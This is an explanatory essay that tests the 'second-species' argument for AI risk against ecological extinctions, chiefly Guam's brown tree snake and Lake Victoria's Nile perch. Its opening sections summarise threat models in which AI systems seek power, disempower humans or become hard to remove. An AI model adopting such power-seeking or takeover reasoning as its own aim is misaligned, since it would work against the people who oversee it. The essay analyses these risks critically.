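# Can a species drive others to extinction without being far more intelligent, and what follows for AI?

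## The argument from intelligence and the biological challenge to it

According to the second-species argument, artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humans in the same way that humans have endangered other animals, by being more capable than they are. People who make this argument usually describe the danger as a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost every cognitive task. But a snake, a fish and a fungus have each contributed to the loss of other species, and a fungus is not more intelligent than a frog. People who study AI risk disagree about whether such cases apply to machines, partly because they treat several different claims as one.

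### The premises and the objections to them

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes that humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. Ngo sets out the argument about AI in four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will as a result gain control of humanity's future. Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of all this happening without a concerted effort to prevent it, and is most confident in the first premise and least confident that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own. Ngo also concedes that intelligence alone did not make humans successful, since they also had a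 relentless drive to survive and thrive. Natural selection gives every organism something that works like such a drive, but an AI will not necessarily have one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the gorilla problem. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that because intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, humans face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. Power here means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. A highly competent system with a fixed objective that people specified badly is enough to create this problem, even if it never develops a will of its own.

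The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given a long and a very short version of the argument. The short version, in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith 2024), has one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes "That's scary." Carlsmith describes it as an intuition pump, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) had already listed its weaknesses. Carlsmith points out there that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. A lone human without education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. And chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans can shape many aspects of how they build AI, though whether they can shape enough of them is a further question.

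Carlsmith's main argument therefore relies little on the comparison with chimpanzees. It has six premises, which concern incentives, the difficulty of giving AIs the right objectives, and the usefulness of power for almost any objective. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still treats it as a leading formulation. The argument requires less than superintelligence. The AIs must outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and be able to plan and to understand what holding power would do for them. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent.

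*Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an entry in the research project AI Impacts' catalogue of arguments about AI risk, starts from a biological premise. The premise is that humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, primarily because of superior cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, for example, people tend to get it. According to the argument, if another "species" appeared with abilities superior to those of humans, humans would lose control over the future, and AI will be that species.

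Three objections follow on the same page. First, intelligence does not seem to go with dominance among animals, since elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense. Second, "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term that includes arithmetic, which calculators do better than any human without dominating humans. Third, human dominance may come from culture, meaning the ability to communicate and to store information in artifacts, and owe little to the individual brain.

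The elephants are fair evidence against any general law, but there could still be a threshold. Perhaps extra intelligence helps a species little until it can accumulate technology, and a great deal after that. Only one living species has crossed that threshold, so the record can't confirm the idea or rule it out.

The more serious difficulty is that human power depends on culture as well as individual intelligence. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can get drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of the people who lived between them. An AI about as intelligent as one human should then, on its own, have about as much power as one human, and its chances of a takeover should be judged against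 the power of a whole society. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. This does not rule out the danger, in Grace's view, because AIs can probably absorb humanity's written knowledge and coordinate with each other better than people do. A correct account of human success may therefore leave them in an even stronger position. The danger then depends more on the number of AI systems and what they have access to than on the intelligence of any single system.

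### Three claims inside one challenge

Elephants do not dominate moths, which suggests that superior intelligence is not sufficient for dominance. Nor is it necessary for causing an extinction, since a fungus can destroy a species of frog. The second-species argument depends on something like sufficiency, so examples like the fungus do not refute it. They do count against the idea that an AI must be vastly smarter than humans to be a mortal danger to them. People easily draw that conclusion from the argument, although it does not follow.

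The biological challenge to that thought breaks into three claims, which need different evidence.

- The necessity claim: a species does not need superior intelligence to cause another's extinction.
- The frequency claim: extinctions of this kind happen often enough to matter, and are more than freak events.
- The transfer claim: what holds between species also holds between AI systems and humans.

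One well-documented case is enough to establish the necessity claim. The frequency claim requires some idea of how many encounters between species end with both still alive. Biology alone can't settle the transfer claim, which depends on what AIs consume, how they multiply and how humans can respond. The necessity claim can therefore be true while the transfer claim is false. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept the first and reject the second in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*.

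A more recent exchange divides along the same line. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that copy themselves with heritable differences and so undergo natural selection. They argue that an organism can harm or manipulate another without being more intelligent. The example in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* is the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. Rabies supports the claim about harm but not a claim about extinction, since mammals have lived alongside it for a very long time. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees with the three that the debate focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence. According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply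 to Boudry* (2026), he also accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but disagrees with them about how close it is.

The biological cases also differ from the second-species argument in their outcome. The argument concludes that humans would be disempowered, meaning they would lose control of their future. This can happen with or without extinction, and gorillas, for example, are still alive. A fungus that wipes out a frog species causes an extinction without taking control of anything. Evidence that unintelligent organisms can exterminate more intelligent ones is therefore not yet evidence that unintelligent machines could take control from humans.

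### What it means to call one species more intelligent

All of this assumes that biologists can rank species by intelligence, but they can do so only roughly and do not agree on a definition. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, note that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected at least 71 definitions, and adopt the pair's own summary, the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." That definition suits AI research but not this question. If intelligence means success across environments, a weed that spreads over five continents starts to look intelligent, and the necessity claim becomes false almost by definition. The question is worth asking only if "intelligence" refers to what goes on inside the animal. Carlsmith uses the word this way, for a cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering.

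Brain size is the easiest thing to measure. Elephant and whale brains are several times larger than human ones, so many researchers use relative brain size instead, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* rejects this correction too, on the grounds that brains from different animal groups are not comparable and that body size is not the main factor controlling brain size. Crows also fit poorly in a ranking by absolute size. Their brains are far smaller than those of macaques or apes, yet Gogola and colleagues describe abilities comparable to those of some primates, including making and using tools.

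Tests of learning and problem solving come closer to measuring intelligence, but the results depend on the design of the test as well as the animal's ability. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and earns a reward by choosing the circle over another shape. The experimenter then switches to new stimuli to check whether the animal has learned to choose the match or has only memorized the displays. For years, monkeys passed this test and pigeons mostly did not. Colombo and Scarf (2020) explain in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* that pigeons transferred the rule to new stimuli as well as monkeys did once experimenters changed the training. The pigeons had to peck the sample twenty times before the choices appeared, and they trained on three stimuli instead of two, which raised the number of displays to memorize from four to twelve.

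Because of results like this, researchers still debate the psychologist Euan Macphail's 1985 proposal that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence at all. Colombo and Scarf find no differences in kind, but think that species differ in how carefully one must arrange the conditions before an ability shows. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* rejects the proposal, citing robust differences even among birds, but shares Macphail's doubt that intelligence declines in step with evolutionary distance from humans. This literature does not provide a single scale of intelligence. Russell thinks no such scale would fit AI either, because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while a chess program does the reverse. Russell concludes that there will be no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence."

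An animal can also behave cleverly without having worked anything out. *Arthropod Intelligence?* borrows the term "Darwinian creature" for an organism whose solutions evolved by natural selection, through trial and error over many generations. Much of what makes a predator or a parasite deadly evolved this way.

We can rank some species by intelligence without a scale. A fungus has no nervous system, so it ranks below a frog on any account of cognition. Close relatives such as Neanderthals and modern humans are harder to compare, because the gap, if there was one, may be smaller than the error in any method of measuring it.

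### Why extinction is not the usual result

Extinction is the death of the last member of a species. Local extinction is the loss of a species from one place while it survives elsewhere. Wolves, for example, are locally extinct in Britain. For a species that lives on only one island or in one lake, the two can be the same event, which is one reason so many known extinctions come from such places. Many of these extinctions involve an invasive species, which is one that people have moved to a new place, where it spreads and does harm. A species' niche is the resources and conditions it lives on, such as its food, its nesting sites and the temperatures it can stand.

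*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" in the strict biological sense, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. The collapse of civilization would not meet this definition. People live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that could wreck the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill the survivors.

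A short equation shows why finishing a species off is hard:

dN/dt = (births − deaths) × N

N is the number of individuals, dN/dt is the speed at which that number changes, and births and deaths are yearly rates per individual. Suppose 10,000 animals have a death rate 0.05 above their birth rate. The population halves about every 14 years and takes about 184 years to fall to a single animal. If births overtake deaths at any point, even with forty animals left, the population grows again, so whatever is killing the species has to keep deaths above births until the end. When few animals are left, one bad winter or a run of male offspring can wipe out a population that would have held steady on average. Before then, the survivors often benefit from having fewer animals share the same food and nesting sites.

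A predator has a further problem, which is that it is eating its own livelihood. Take an invented predator of which each individual catches 1 percent of the prey population a year, needs ten kills to produce one offspring, and has a yearly death rate of 0.5. With 1,000 prey about, it makes ten kills and has one offspring, and predators multiply. With 500 prey, births and deaths among the predators balance. With 100 prey, each predator makes one kill a year, has a tenth of an offspring, and the predators die five times as fast as they breed. Pressure on the prey eases and its numbers recover. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the mathematics of this cycle in the 1920s. In their model the break-even number of prey is

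m / (e × a)

where m is the predator's death rate, e the offspring it gets from each kill, and a the share of the prey that one predator catches in a year.

Intelligence can affect this formula by raising a. A cleverer hunter that catches twice the share can live on half as many prey, 250 instead of 500, and so leaves them rarer and more exposed to bad luck. But the break-even number never reaches zero, however good the hunter, so skill alone does not stop a predator from depending on its prey.

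Parasites face a similar limit. An infection persists only if each infected host passes it to at least one other, on average, before dying or recovering. Where hosts catch the disease through chance contact with each other, transmission becomes harder as hosts grow scarce, and below some density the outbreak ends with hosts still alive. Killing quickly limits a parasite's spread further, because a dead host usually stops transmitting it.

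The brake works only while the killer's numbers depend on the victim's. It failed in each of the following cases because the species that did the damage could stay numerous as its victims declined, or had never depended on them.

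## The brown tree snake on Guam

Guam is a US island territory in the western Pacific, 45 km long and 4 km across at its narrowest point. Before people arrived, the only land vertebrates to reach it were those that could fly and small ones, such as lizards, whose eggs could survive weeks on floating vegetation. The brown tree snake (*Boiga irregularis*) is native to Australia, New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and parts of Indonesia. It reached Guam after the Second World War, and people first sighted it there in the 1950s. According to the US Geological Survey page *What is the brown treesnake?*, it probably stowed away on cargo ships from New Guinea. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* puts the founding group at ten snakes or fewer, possibly a single pregnant female. Their descendants spread across the whole island within a few decades.

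### How the forests emptied

Guam's birds disappeared from south to north. Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar recount in *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (1997) that wildlife officers in the 1960s noticed that the southern third of the island had no birds. By the end of the 1970s the birdless area covered the southern two-thirds. By 1985 most species were gone or survived only in small pockets at the northern tip.

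Disease was the leading explanation at first, because introduced diseases had already ravaged the birds of Hawaii. Others suspected the pesticides used heavily on the island after the war to control mosquitoes. Guam's wildlife agency hired an avian pathologist, Julie Savidge, to find the disease. She sampled birds for bacteria, viruses and parasites and examined 105 carcasses, but found no infection that could explain the losses (Savidge 1986, *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*). She also brought in healthy birds from the US mainland and the nearby island of Saipan and kept them where native birds still lived. She exposed 106 of them to mosquitoes and other carriers of disease and shielded another 80. About a third received a drug that suppresses the immune system, which should have made any infection easier to detect. Death rates in the exposed and shielded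 groups did not differ significantly.

She also worked with pesticide specialists and found no evidence that pesticides were the cause. Habitat loss is a poor explanation too. Naval bombardment during the war leveled some of the forests, and an exotic legume then replaced native trees over vast areas, but no native bird is known to have died out as a result.

The evidence for the snake was much better. It was the only bird predator found on Guam but not on the neighbouring islands, where bird numbers held fairly steady. It had spread north at about the same time as the birds retreated. Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, also reports a field test using traps baited with live birds. Snakes attacked the bait birds at exceptionally high rates where wild birds had declined, and seldom or never where wild birds were stable.

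When Savidge presented this conclusion to the American Ornithologists' Union in 1983, some of the audience did not believe that a snake could do so much damage. Many of them came to accept it because of the number of snakes. Large snakes that live away from water and dens usually reach 1 to 10 per hectare, but Rodda and colleagues estimate that the brown tree snake peaked at about 100. They also calculate that the forest can't have held more than about 26 birds per hectare. At the peak, snakes outnumbered birds about four to one and outweighed them by at least as much. In theory a predator population can weigh at most about a quarter as much as its prey, so birds cannot have been the snakes' main food.

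### Local extinctions, full extinctions and rescues

Most of the bird species that Guam lost still live elsewhere. The island had 12 native forest birds. A 2017 tally by Island Conservation listed six as locally extinct, one species and one subspecies as extinct everywhere, and one species and one subspecies as extinct in the wild. Only the Micronesian starling and the Mariana swiftlet remained in Guam's forests. The Guam flycatcher, the one species that died out everywhere, had lived on no other island.

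Two more bird species would probably have gone extinct, like the flycatcher, if people had not caught the last of them. One is the Guam kingfisher, or sihek. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Extinct in the Wild Sihek Arrive at Palmyra Atoll* (2024) says that zoos took 28 kingfishers into captivity. The species has been extinct in the wild since 1988. In September 2024 conservationists released nine young birds on Palmyra, a snake-free atoll about 3,700 miles east of Guam. These birds laid the first wild sihek eggs in almost 40 years, according to The Nature Conservancy, and Colossal Foundation's *The Sihek Takes Flight Again at Palmyra Atoll* reports that all nine were alive after 18 months. In November 2026 Z100 Portland's *Rare Oregon Zoo Bird Headed For Wild Release* (2026) reported that the recovery program had picked five more birds for a second release. The program has 81 males and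 44 females, but the birds still cannot return to Guam because of the snakes.

The other is the Guam rail, or ko'ko', a ground-living bird. Conservationists caught 22 rails in 1983, and the species had vanished from the wild by 1987. In *5-Year Review*, a 2025 assessment for the Fish and Wildlife Service, Tornito and Cayanan count between 122 and 148 living birds, with only 11 breeding pairs in captivity. The last confirmed wild population, of 22 to 48 birds, lives on Cocos Island, off Guam's southern shore. Another released population, on the island of Rota, has probably died out. The main threats there were feral cats and wildfire, so removing the snake from Guam would not by itself make the species safe.

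### Why the snakes did not run out of food

Guam's birds were naive prey. They had evolved without snake predators and had no protective behaviors against the brown tree snake, according to FORT's *Extinctions and Loss of Species from Guam*, a US government page. The snake climbs trees at night, when birds are roosting, and also eats eggs and nestlings. Savidge lists only urban areas, concrete or metal structures, and savanna as places out of its reach.

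Naivety can't fully explain the declines, because introduced birds declined too, and several of them came from parts of Asia where snakes hunt in trees. A defence that works against an occasional snake may fail against a hundred per hectare.

The snakes reached and kept that density because they had alternative prey, meaning other food that keeps a predator numerous while its rarer prey declines. On Guam this was mostly small lizards. Lizards are the main prey found in the stomachs of snakes of every size, according to the National Academies, and young snakes eat little else. A snake could therefore grow up without ever catching a bird. Six of the 12 native lizard species have also disappeared from Guam, but enough small reptiles remained to feed the snakes. Snakes can also go without food when prey is scarce.

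Alternative prey lowers the break-even number of prey in the Lotka–Volterra model, m / (e × a), where m is the predator's death rate. If lizards alone give each snake enough food for b offspring a year, the number of birds at which snakes break even becomes

(m − b) / (e × a)

For a snake with the same rates as the invented predator earlier, the number drops from 500 birds to 200 if lizards support 0.3 offspring a year. If lizards support 0.5, it drops to zero, which could never happen through hunting skill alone.

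An invented example shows the effect on the birds. Suppose that 10,000 birds would grow at a rate of 0.5 a year if left alone, and that a fixed number of snakes kills them at a rate of 0.7 a year. The population shrinks by the difference, 0.2 a year, so after t years it is

N = 10,000 × exp(−0.2t)

where exp is the exponential function. The population halves about every three and a half years and is down to one bird after about 46 years.

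Now suppose the snakes eat only birds, and their numbers fall in proportion to the number of birds. When half the birds are gone, half the snakes are too, and the loss rate is 0.35 instead of 0.7. The birds grow at 0.5, so they start to recover. The two rates balance at 10,000 × 0.5 / 0.7, or about 7,143 birds, and the population settles there.

Guam was somewhere between these extremes, because the snakes ate both birds and lizards. If lizards alone can support a share s of the original snakes, the loss rate is

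0.7 × (s + (1 − s) × N / 10,000)

| Share of the snakes that lizards can support | What happens to the 10,000 birds |
|---|---|
| None | They settle at about 7,143 |
| 50 percent | They settle at about 4,286 |
| 80 percent | They fall to one in about 133 years |
| All | They fall to one in about 46 years |

Once the share exceeds five-sevenths, or about 71 percent, the snakes that live on lizards are enough to kill birds faster than birds can breed, even when hardly any birds are left. The example understates the risk to the birds in one respect, because it assumes that snake numbers adjust at once. Real snakes can fast, so their numbers would fall more slowly than those of their prey, and a small bird population might die out during the delay.

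Snakes elsewhere seldom have this effect. They breed slowly compared with rodents or frogs, and their numbers usually follow the supply of prey without controlling it. Rodda and colleagues know of no evidence that snakes routinely reduce their prey except on small islands. Introduced predators as a group have contributed to 142 extinctions worldwide, by Island Conservation's count, but no one had implicated a snake before Guam.

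### Snake and bird cognition

The brown tree snake hunts both by waiting in ambush, as most rattlesnakes do, and by searching for food, as garter snakes typically do. It probably relies on sight to catch a fleeing lizard and on smell to find a hidden egg. Its foraging decisions appear to be more sophisticated than those of a garter snake, which will often try to swallow a cotton swab that smells of prey.

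The brown tree snake does not seem very sophisticated, judging by its attacks on people. Rodda and colleagues describe more than 160 snakebite cases in Guam's emergency rooms. The typical victim was a sleeping infant under six months old. Many victims had several bites, as if the snake kept trying to get a better grip on something far too large to swallow. Rodda and colleagues admit that inferring an animal's motives is risky, but the bites look more like feeding than self-defence.

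Biologists attribute the snake's success to its diet, climbing and nocturnal habits, and recently also to its genes. University at Buffalo's *How an invasive snake took over Guam* (2026) describes a study of how such an inbred population could thrive. The researchers found more than 19,000 places where the snakes' DNA differed because stretches had been duplicated, deleted or rearranged. These differences were concentrated in genes for immunity and smell. This hidden diversity may have helped the snakes, but it is unclear whether it arose before or after they reached Guam.

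Among Guam's birds, the Mariana crow is the best candidate for a clever species, since some of its relatives make and use tools. It outlasted most of the island's other native forest birds and was one of three species still there in 1996, but only five crows were left, and the species has since disappeared from Guam. Intelligence may have helped it last longer, or adult crows may just have been too big for most of the snakes, which are usually about a metre long. The starling, which has no reputation for cleverness, still survives on Guam. Its one viable population in 1996 lived in an urban area, where Savidge had found refuges from the snake.

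This evidence doesn't show exactly how the snake's intelligence compares with each bird's. For the necessity claim, it matters only whether the snake was far more intelligent than the flycatcher it helped exterminate, and it is hard to find any sign that it was. The snake needed humans, a more intelligent species, only to carry it across the sea.

### Decades of snake control

Guam also offers some evidence on whether a far more intelligent species can control a less intelligent one, since people have been trying to control the snake for decades. Their best results have come from containment. Since 1994, according to the U.S. Navy, workers have trapped snakes along airfield fences and used trained dogs to search outgoing cargo. The United States spends several million dollars a year on these inspections. Stowaways have still turned up as far away as Spain, but the snake was not known to have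 established a breeding population outside Guam until 2020, when one was discovered on Cocos Island, the rail's last wild refuge.

Removal has been much harder. *Adaptive resource management* (Nafus, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to clear snakes from a five-hectare enclosure on Guam, about one ten-thousandth of the island. The team dropped toxic baits from the air, put out larger baits of mice and birds, set traps with live lures, and caught snakes by hand. Each method either removed many snakes or caught some that had resisted earlier methods, but the team never got them all. Birds nonetheless responded after the team added live birds as lures, and rodents increased once there were fewer snakes. The birds' response is also useful evidence about the original losses, because it comes from removing snakes, whereas Savidge had to rely largely on comparing places that had more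 or fewer of them.

The snake's habits make it hard to target. *Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals* found that after a large meal, the snake is less active for about five to seven days and responds less to lures and baits. This makes new populations especially hard to eradicate, because they tend to start where prey is plentiful. Missing baits are not a reliable measure of success, because other animals, including ants, also take them, according to *A comparative evaluation of bait types taken by brown treesnakes* (2025). On Cocos Island, people have removed 130 snakes since 2020. Telemundo Nebraska's *Snake Blitz Returns* reports that 90 volunteers then found none in two searches. That is encouraging, but people easily miss a nocturnal animal that looks like a vine.

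The 1990 recovery plan for the Guam rail included the goal of controlling or eradicating the snake on Guam, and reviewers in 2009 still marked that goal as unmet. In 2025, reviewers rated a broader goal, the effective management of introduced predators, as partly met.

The record suggests that a large advantage in intelligence does not make removing an animal quick or cheap once it has spread through 541 square kilometres of forest and towns. The record does not show that people cannot remove the snake, because several million dollars a year is a small effort for a rich country, and anyone who clears a forest of snakes has to spare the other animals in it. Intelligence has helped more in keeping the snake off other islands and in breeding the kingfisher and the rail in captivity. It might have helped most in the 1950s, when the snakes were still few, but nobody identified them as the cause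 of the bird losses until Savidge did about thirty years later.

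## Animals introduced on purpose: the Nile perch and the rosy wolfsnail

The brown tree snake reached Guam by accident, but people deliberately introduced the Nile perch to Lake Victoria and the rosy wolfsnail to the islands around Tahiti because they expected these predators to be useful. Most of the animals that disappeared afterwards were fish and snails, like the predators.

### Why officials stocked Lake Victoria

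Lake Victoria, which Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda share, is about the size of Ireland. In the early twentieth century it held more than 500 species of haplochromine cichlids, most of them small, bony fish found nowhere else. Local fishermen caught and ate them, but British colonial officials called them trash fish. The Nile perch (*Lates niloticus*), which eats other fish, can grow to more than two metres and 200 kilograms. It is native to the Nile and several African lakes, including Lake Albert.

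Two men at the Uganda Game and Fisheries Department pushed to introduce the perch, as Pringle recounts in *The Origins of the Nile Perch in Lake Victoria* (2005). Bruce Kinloch, the chief game warden, wanted a large fish for sport, while Don Rhodes, the chief fisheries officer, wanted more food and income from the lake. The perch would eat small fish that the British couldn't sell and grow large enough to be sold themselves. Michael Graham, who surveyed the lake in 1927 and 1928, had often heard the idea and warned of "the utmost danger" unless extensive research came first. In the 1950s, government fisheries scientists at Jinja, in Uganda, largely agreed, and wanted to see first what happened in nearby Lake Kyoga, where officials had stocked perch in 1955. They didn't begin their own study of the fish until 1959, partly because they lacked money.

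By then the perch was probably already in Lake Victoria. According to Pringle's *The Nile Perch in Lake Victoria* (2005), a former fish guard wrote to a newspaper in 1978 that he and several others had put it there in August 1954 on a senior officer's orders. Department officials always said that the fish had come through the turbines of a dam, but Pringle thinks the evidence points strongly to secret stocking. In 1960 fishermen brought in eight perch. Opposition faded once it was clear that the fish was breeding, and officials openly added several hundred more in 1962 and 1963.

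### The lag before the population explosion

For about twenty years the plan seemed to have failed. Fishermen seldom caught a perch, and catches of native fish looked stable. Then the perch population exploded, first in Kenya in 1979, then in Uganda in 1982 and Tanzania in 1983.

Biologists looked for a trigger. One suggestion was that cichlids had been eating young perch or competing with them for food, until heavy fishing thinned the cichlids out. The perch would then have been held back by an Allee effect, which is growth that improves with numbers. Downing, Galic and colleagues (2013), in *Was Lates Late?*, checked whether the delay needed a special explanation at all. They used the logistic equation, the standard description of a population growing towards a limit:

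dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the total weight of perch in the lake, r is their yearly growth rate when they are few, and K is the weight that the lake can support. While N is tiny, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and growth is exponential. As N approaches K, growth stops. Downing and colleagues took r = 0.73 and K = 963,200 tonnes from other research, and assumed that the founders in 1954 were four fish, each 20 cm long, with a combined weight of about 0.39 kg. With those numbers the equation gives:

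| Year | Weight of perch in the lake | Share of what the lake can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 0.6 tonnes | Less than 0.0001 percent |
| 1974 | 850 tonnes | 0.09 percent |
| 1979 | 32,000 tonnes | 3 percent |
| 1984 | 550,000 tonnes | 57 percent |

The perch's total weight doubles about every eleven months throughout the first 25 years. Downing and colleagues date the start of the boom to when the perch pass 5 percent of the limit, which happens about 25 years after stocking, as it did in reality. This steady growth is enough to produce the boom without a separate trigger. If officials had released about twice as many fish, the boom would have started only a year earlier.

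It depends much more on the growth rate. Ordinary exponential growth is the simplest explanation for the boom in Lake Victoria as a whole, but local conditions evidently mattered too. The boom began in Kenya, although the first fish went in on the Ugandan side, and in Lake Kyoga it came at least five years sooner than the same method predicts.

The years with little damage were therefore poor evidence of safety. In the mid-1970s, about five years before the perch took over, several ecologists judged the introduction a success. They could have learned a good deal about the danger from the perch population's growth rate, but almost nothing from the damage so far. If Downing and colleagues are right, that growth rate was as high in 1964 as in 1974.

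### The loss of the cichlids and its rival causes

Before the collapse, an hour of trawling in Mwanza Gulf, at the Tanzanian end of the lake, caught an average of 1,140 kg of haplochromines, according to *Two new species of zooplanktivorous haplochromine cichlids from Lake Victoria, Tanzania*. These fish almost vanished from the gulf during the 1980s.

Nobody knows exactly how many species died out. *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria* (Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues, 2024) gives about 200, or 40 percent of the lake's endemic cichlids. *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* puts the number thought extinct at more than 200 out of 700 species, which is closer to 30 percent. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that scientists believed as many as 300 native fish species had disappeared. Many cichlids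 vanished before anyone had formally described them, and a few that biologists had feared extinct have since been found again.

Pollution and fishing had also increased in the lake. Nutrients washed in from farms and growing towns, and *Anthropogenic Eutrophication Drives Major Food Web Changes in Mwanza Gulf, Lake Victoria* dates the start of this pollution there to around 1920. The nutrients fed algae, which clouded the water, and the deeper water lost its oxygen. Murky water can also end a species without killing any fish, because female cichlids choose mates partly by colour. When they can't see the colours, related species interbreed and merge.

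Ngoepe and colleagues tried to separate these causes by timing. They took two mud cores from the bed of Mwanza Gulf, covering about 200 years, and identified 635 fish teeth. In the core nearer the shore, haplochromine teeth became more common until about 1954 and then declined. Perch appeared in trawls in the gulf only in 1961 and in large numbers only in the 1980s, so something else must have started the decline. Ngoepe and colleagues suggest pollution for the smaller cichlids and fishing for the larger ones, and think the perch may then have sped up the collapse.

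The teeth are good evidence that cichlids were already in decline, but weaker evidence of what wiped them out, because they show how common cichlids were as a group and not when any one species disappeared. In the core farther from the shore, the decline began in the early 1800s, a century before the pollution, so pollution can't have started that decline either. Evidence from Lake Nabugabo implicates the perch. Haplochromines also crashed there after the perch was introduced, although nutrient pollution was less severe, and some native cichlids survived in wetlands that the perch did not invade. The perch was probably a major cause of the extinctions in Lake Victoria, but not the only one.

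How the perch drove cichlids to extinction is also disputed. The obvious explanation is that it ate them, but McGee, Borstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *A pharyngeal jaw evolutionary innovation facilitated extinction in Lake Victoria cichlids* that competition for food was also important. Cichlids have a second set of jaws in the throat, a textbook example of a useful evolutionary novelty, which helps them process many kinds of food. These jaws are fused and open only about half as wide as those of the perch, so a fish-eating cichlid can need many hours to deal with its prey, according to National Geographic. This did not matter while all its competitors had the same limitation, but the perch could swallow a fish and go on to the next.

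McGee and colleagues' main evidence is that the fish-eating cichlids were the most likely to die out. Fishing crews had also targeted the largest haplochromines, which might account for some of this pattern. Still, a species' jaw could plausibly make it lose to a rival that is no cleverer in any respect, and none of the competing explanations for the collapse involves intelligence.

Like Guam's snakes, the perch had other prey to live on when the cichlids became scarce: a native minnow, a freshwater shrimp and their own young. The minnow's total weight in the lake increased about sixfold once the cichlids that competed with it for plankton were gone.

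Some cichlids have recovered since heavy fishing reduced the perch in the 1990s. By 2005 plankton-eating cichlids in Mwanza Gulf were more numerous than before the perch came, although only 8 of the original 12 species were there. Surveys between 2001 and 2005 found only one of 30 species that had eaten fish or insects. Some of the survivors have evolved larger gills, which help them live in water with too little oxygen for the perch.

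### An export fishery that depends on the perch

Fishermen distrusted the perch at first. Pringle interviewed fifteen of them in Kenya and Uganda, and some remembered rumours that it caused leprosy or ate children. Within a few years of its arrival in an area, most people had accepted it as food. It also suited foreign buyers because, unlike the native fish, it was large and fleshy enough to fillet. Processing plants opened around the shore and sold fillets to Europe and Israel. The lake's total catch rose from about 100,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s to about 500,000 in 1989, and the catch's landed value rose from about $17 million to more than $80 million, adjusted for inflation.

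By the time biologists understood the damage, many people had good reasons to keep the Nile perch. In 1985 a workshop of European fish biologists called for intensive fishing to cut the perch population drastically, and for captive breeding of the threatened cichlids. FAO's late-1980s review *The Nile Perch Question* judged eradication virtually impossible and noted that fishing families were earning much more than before. Downing and colleagues point out that the filleting factories need constantly high catches to run at capacity.

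Two decades later, officials were worried about having too few perch. Reuters' *Overfishing "annihilating" Uganda's Nile Perch* reports that Uganda's fisheries minister called the fall in stocks "annihilation of the species" and said it had to be reversed. Uganda had earned a record $143 million from perch in 2005. The interests of conservationists and the fishing industry partly overlap, since fishing for perch also gave the cichlids some relief. *Biodiversity and Fishery Sustainability in the Lake Victoria Basin* argues for managing the lake for both. But removing the perch altogether is no longer realistic, for political as well as practical reasons, and people who come to rely on AI systems could find it similarly hard to remove them.

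The gains did not reach everyone, since much of the perch is sold abroad at prices that local people can't afford. The fishermen Pringle interviewed, whom nobody had consulted before the stocking, valued the income but regretted the loss of the other fish.

### The rosy wolfsnail in the Society Islands

The giant African snail (*Lissachatina fulica*) is a crop pest that people have spread across the Pacific. It became established in Hawaii in 1936, and officials and sugar planters began looking for natural enemies in 1947. They released seventeen species of predatory snail, of which at least three became established, according to *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*. Most of the seventeen therefore seem to have died out, and any estimate of how often introduced predators cause disasters should count these failures.

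Officials released the rosy wolfsnail (*Euglandina rosea*) in the Society Islands of French Polynesia, on Tahiti in 1974 and on neighbouring Moorea in 1977, to control the giant African snail. It established itself but failed to control its target. Biologists have since found that the released animals belonged to at least two species, so the people who chose the predator did not know exactly what they were releasing.

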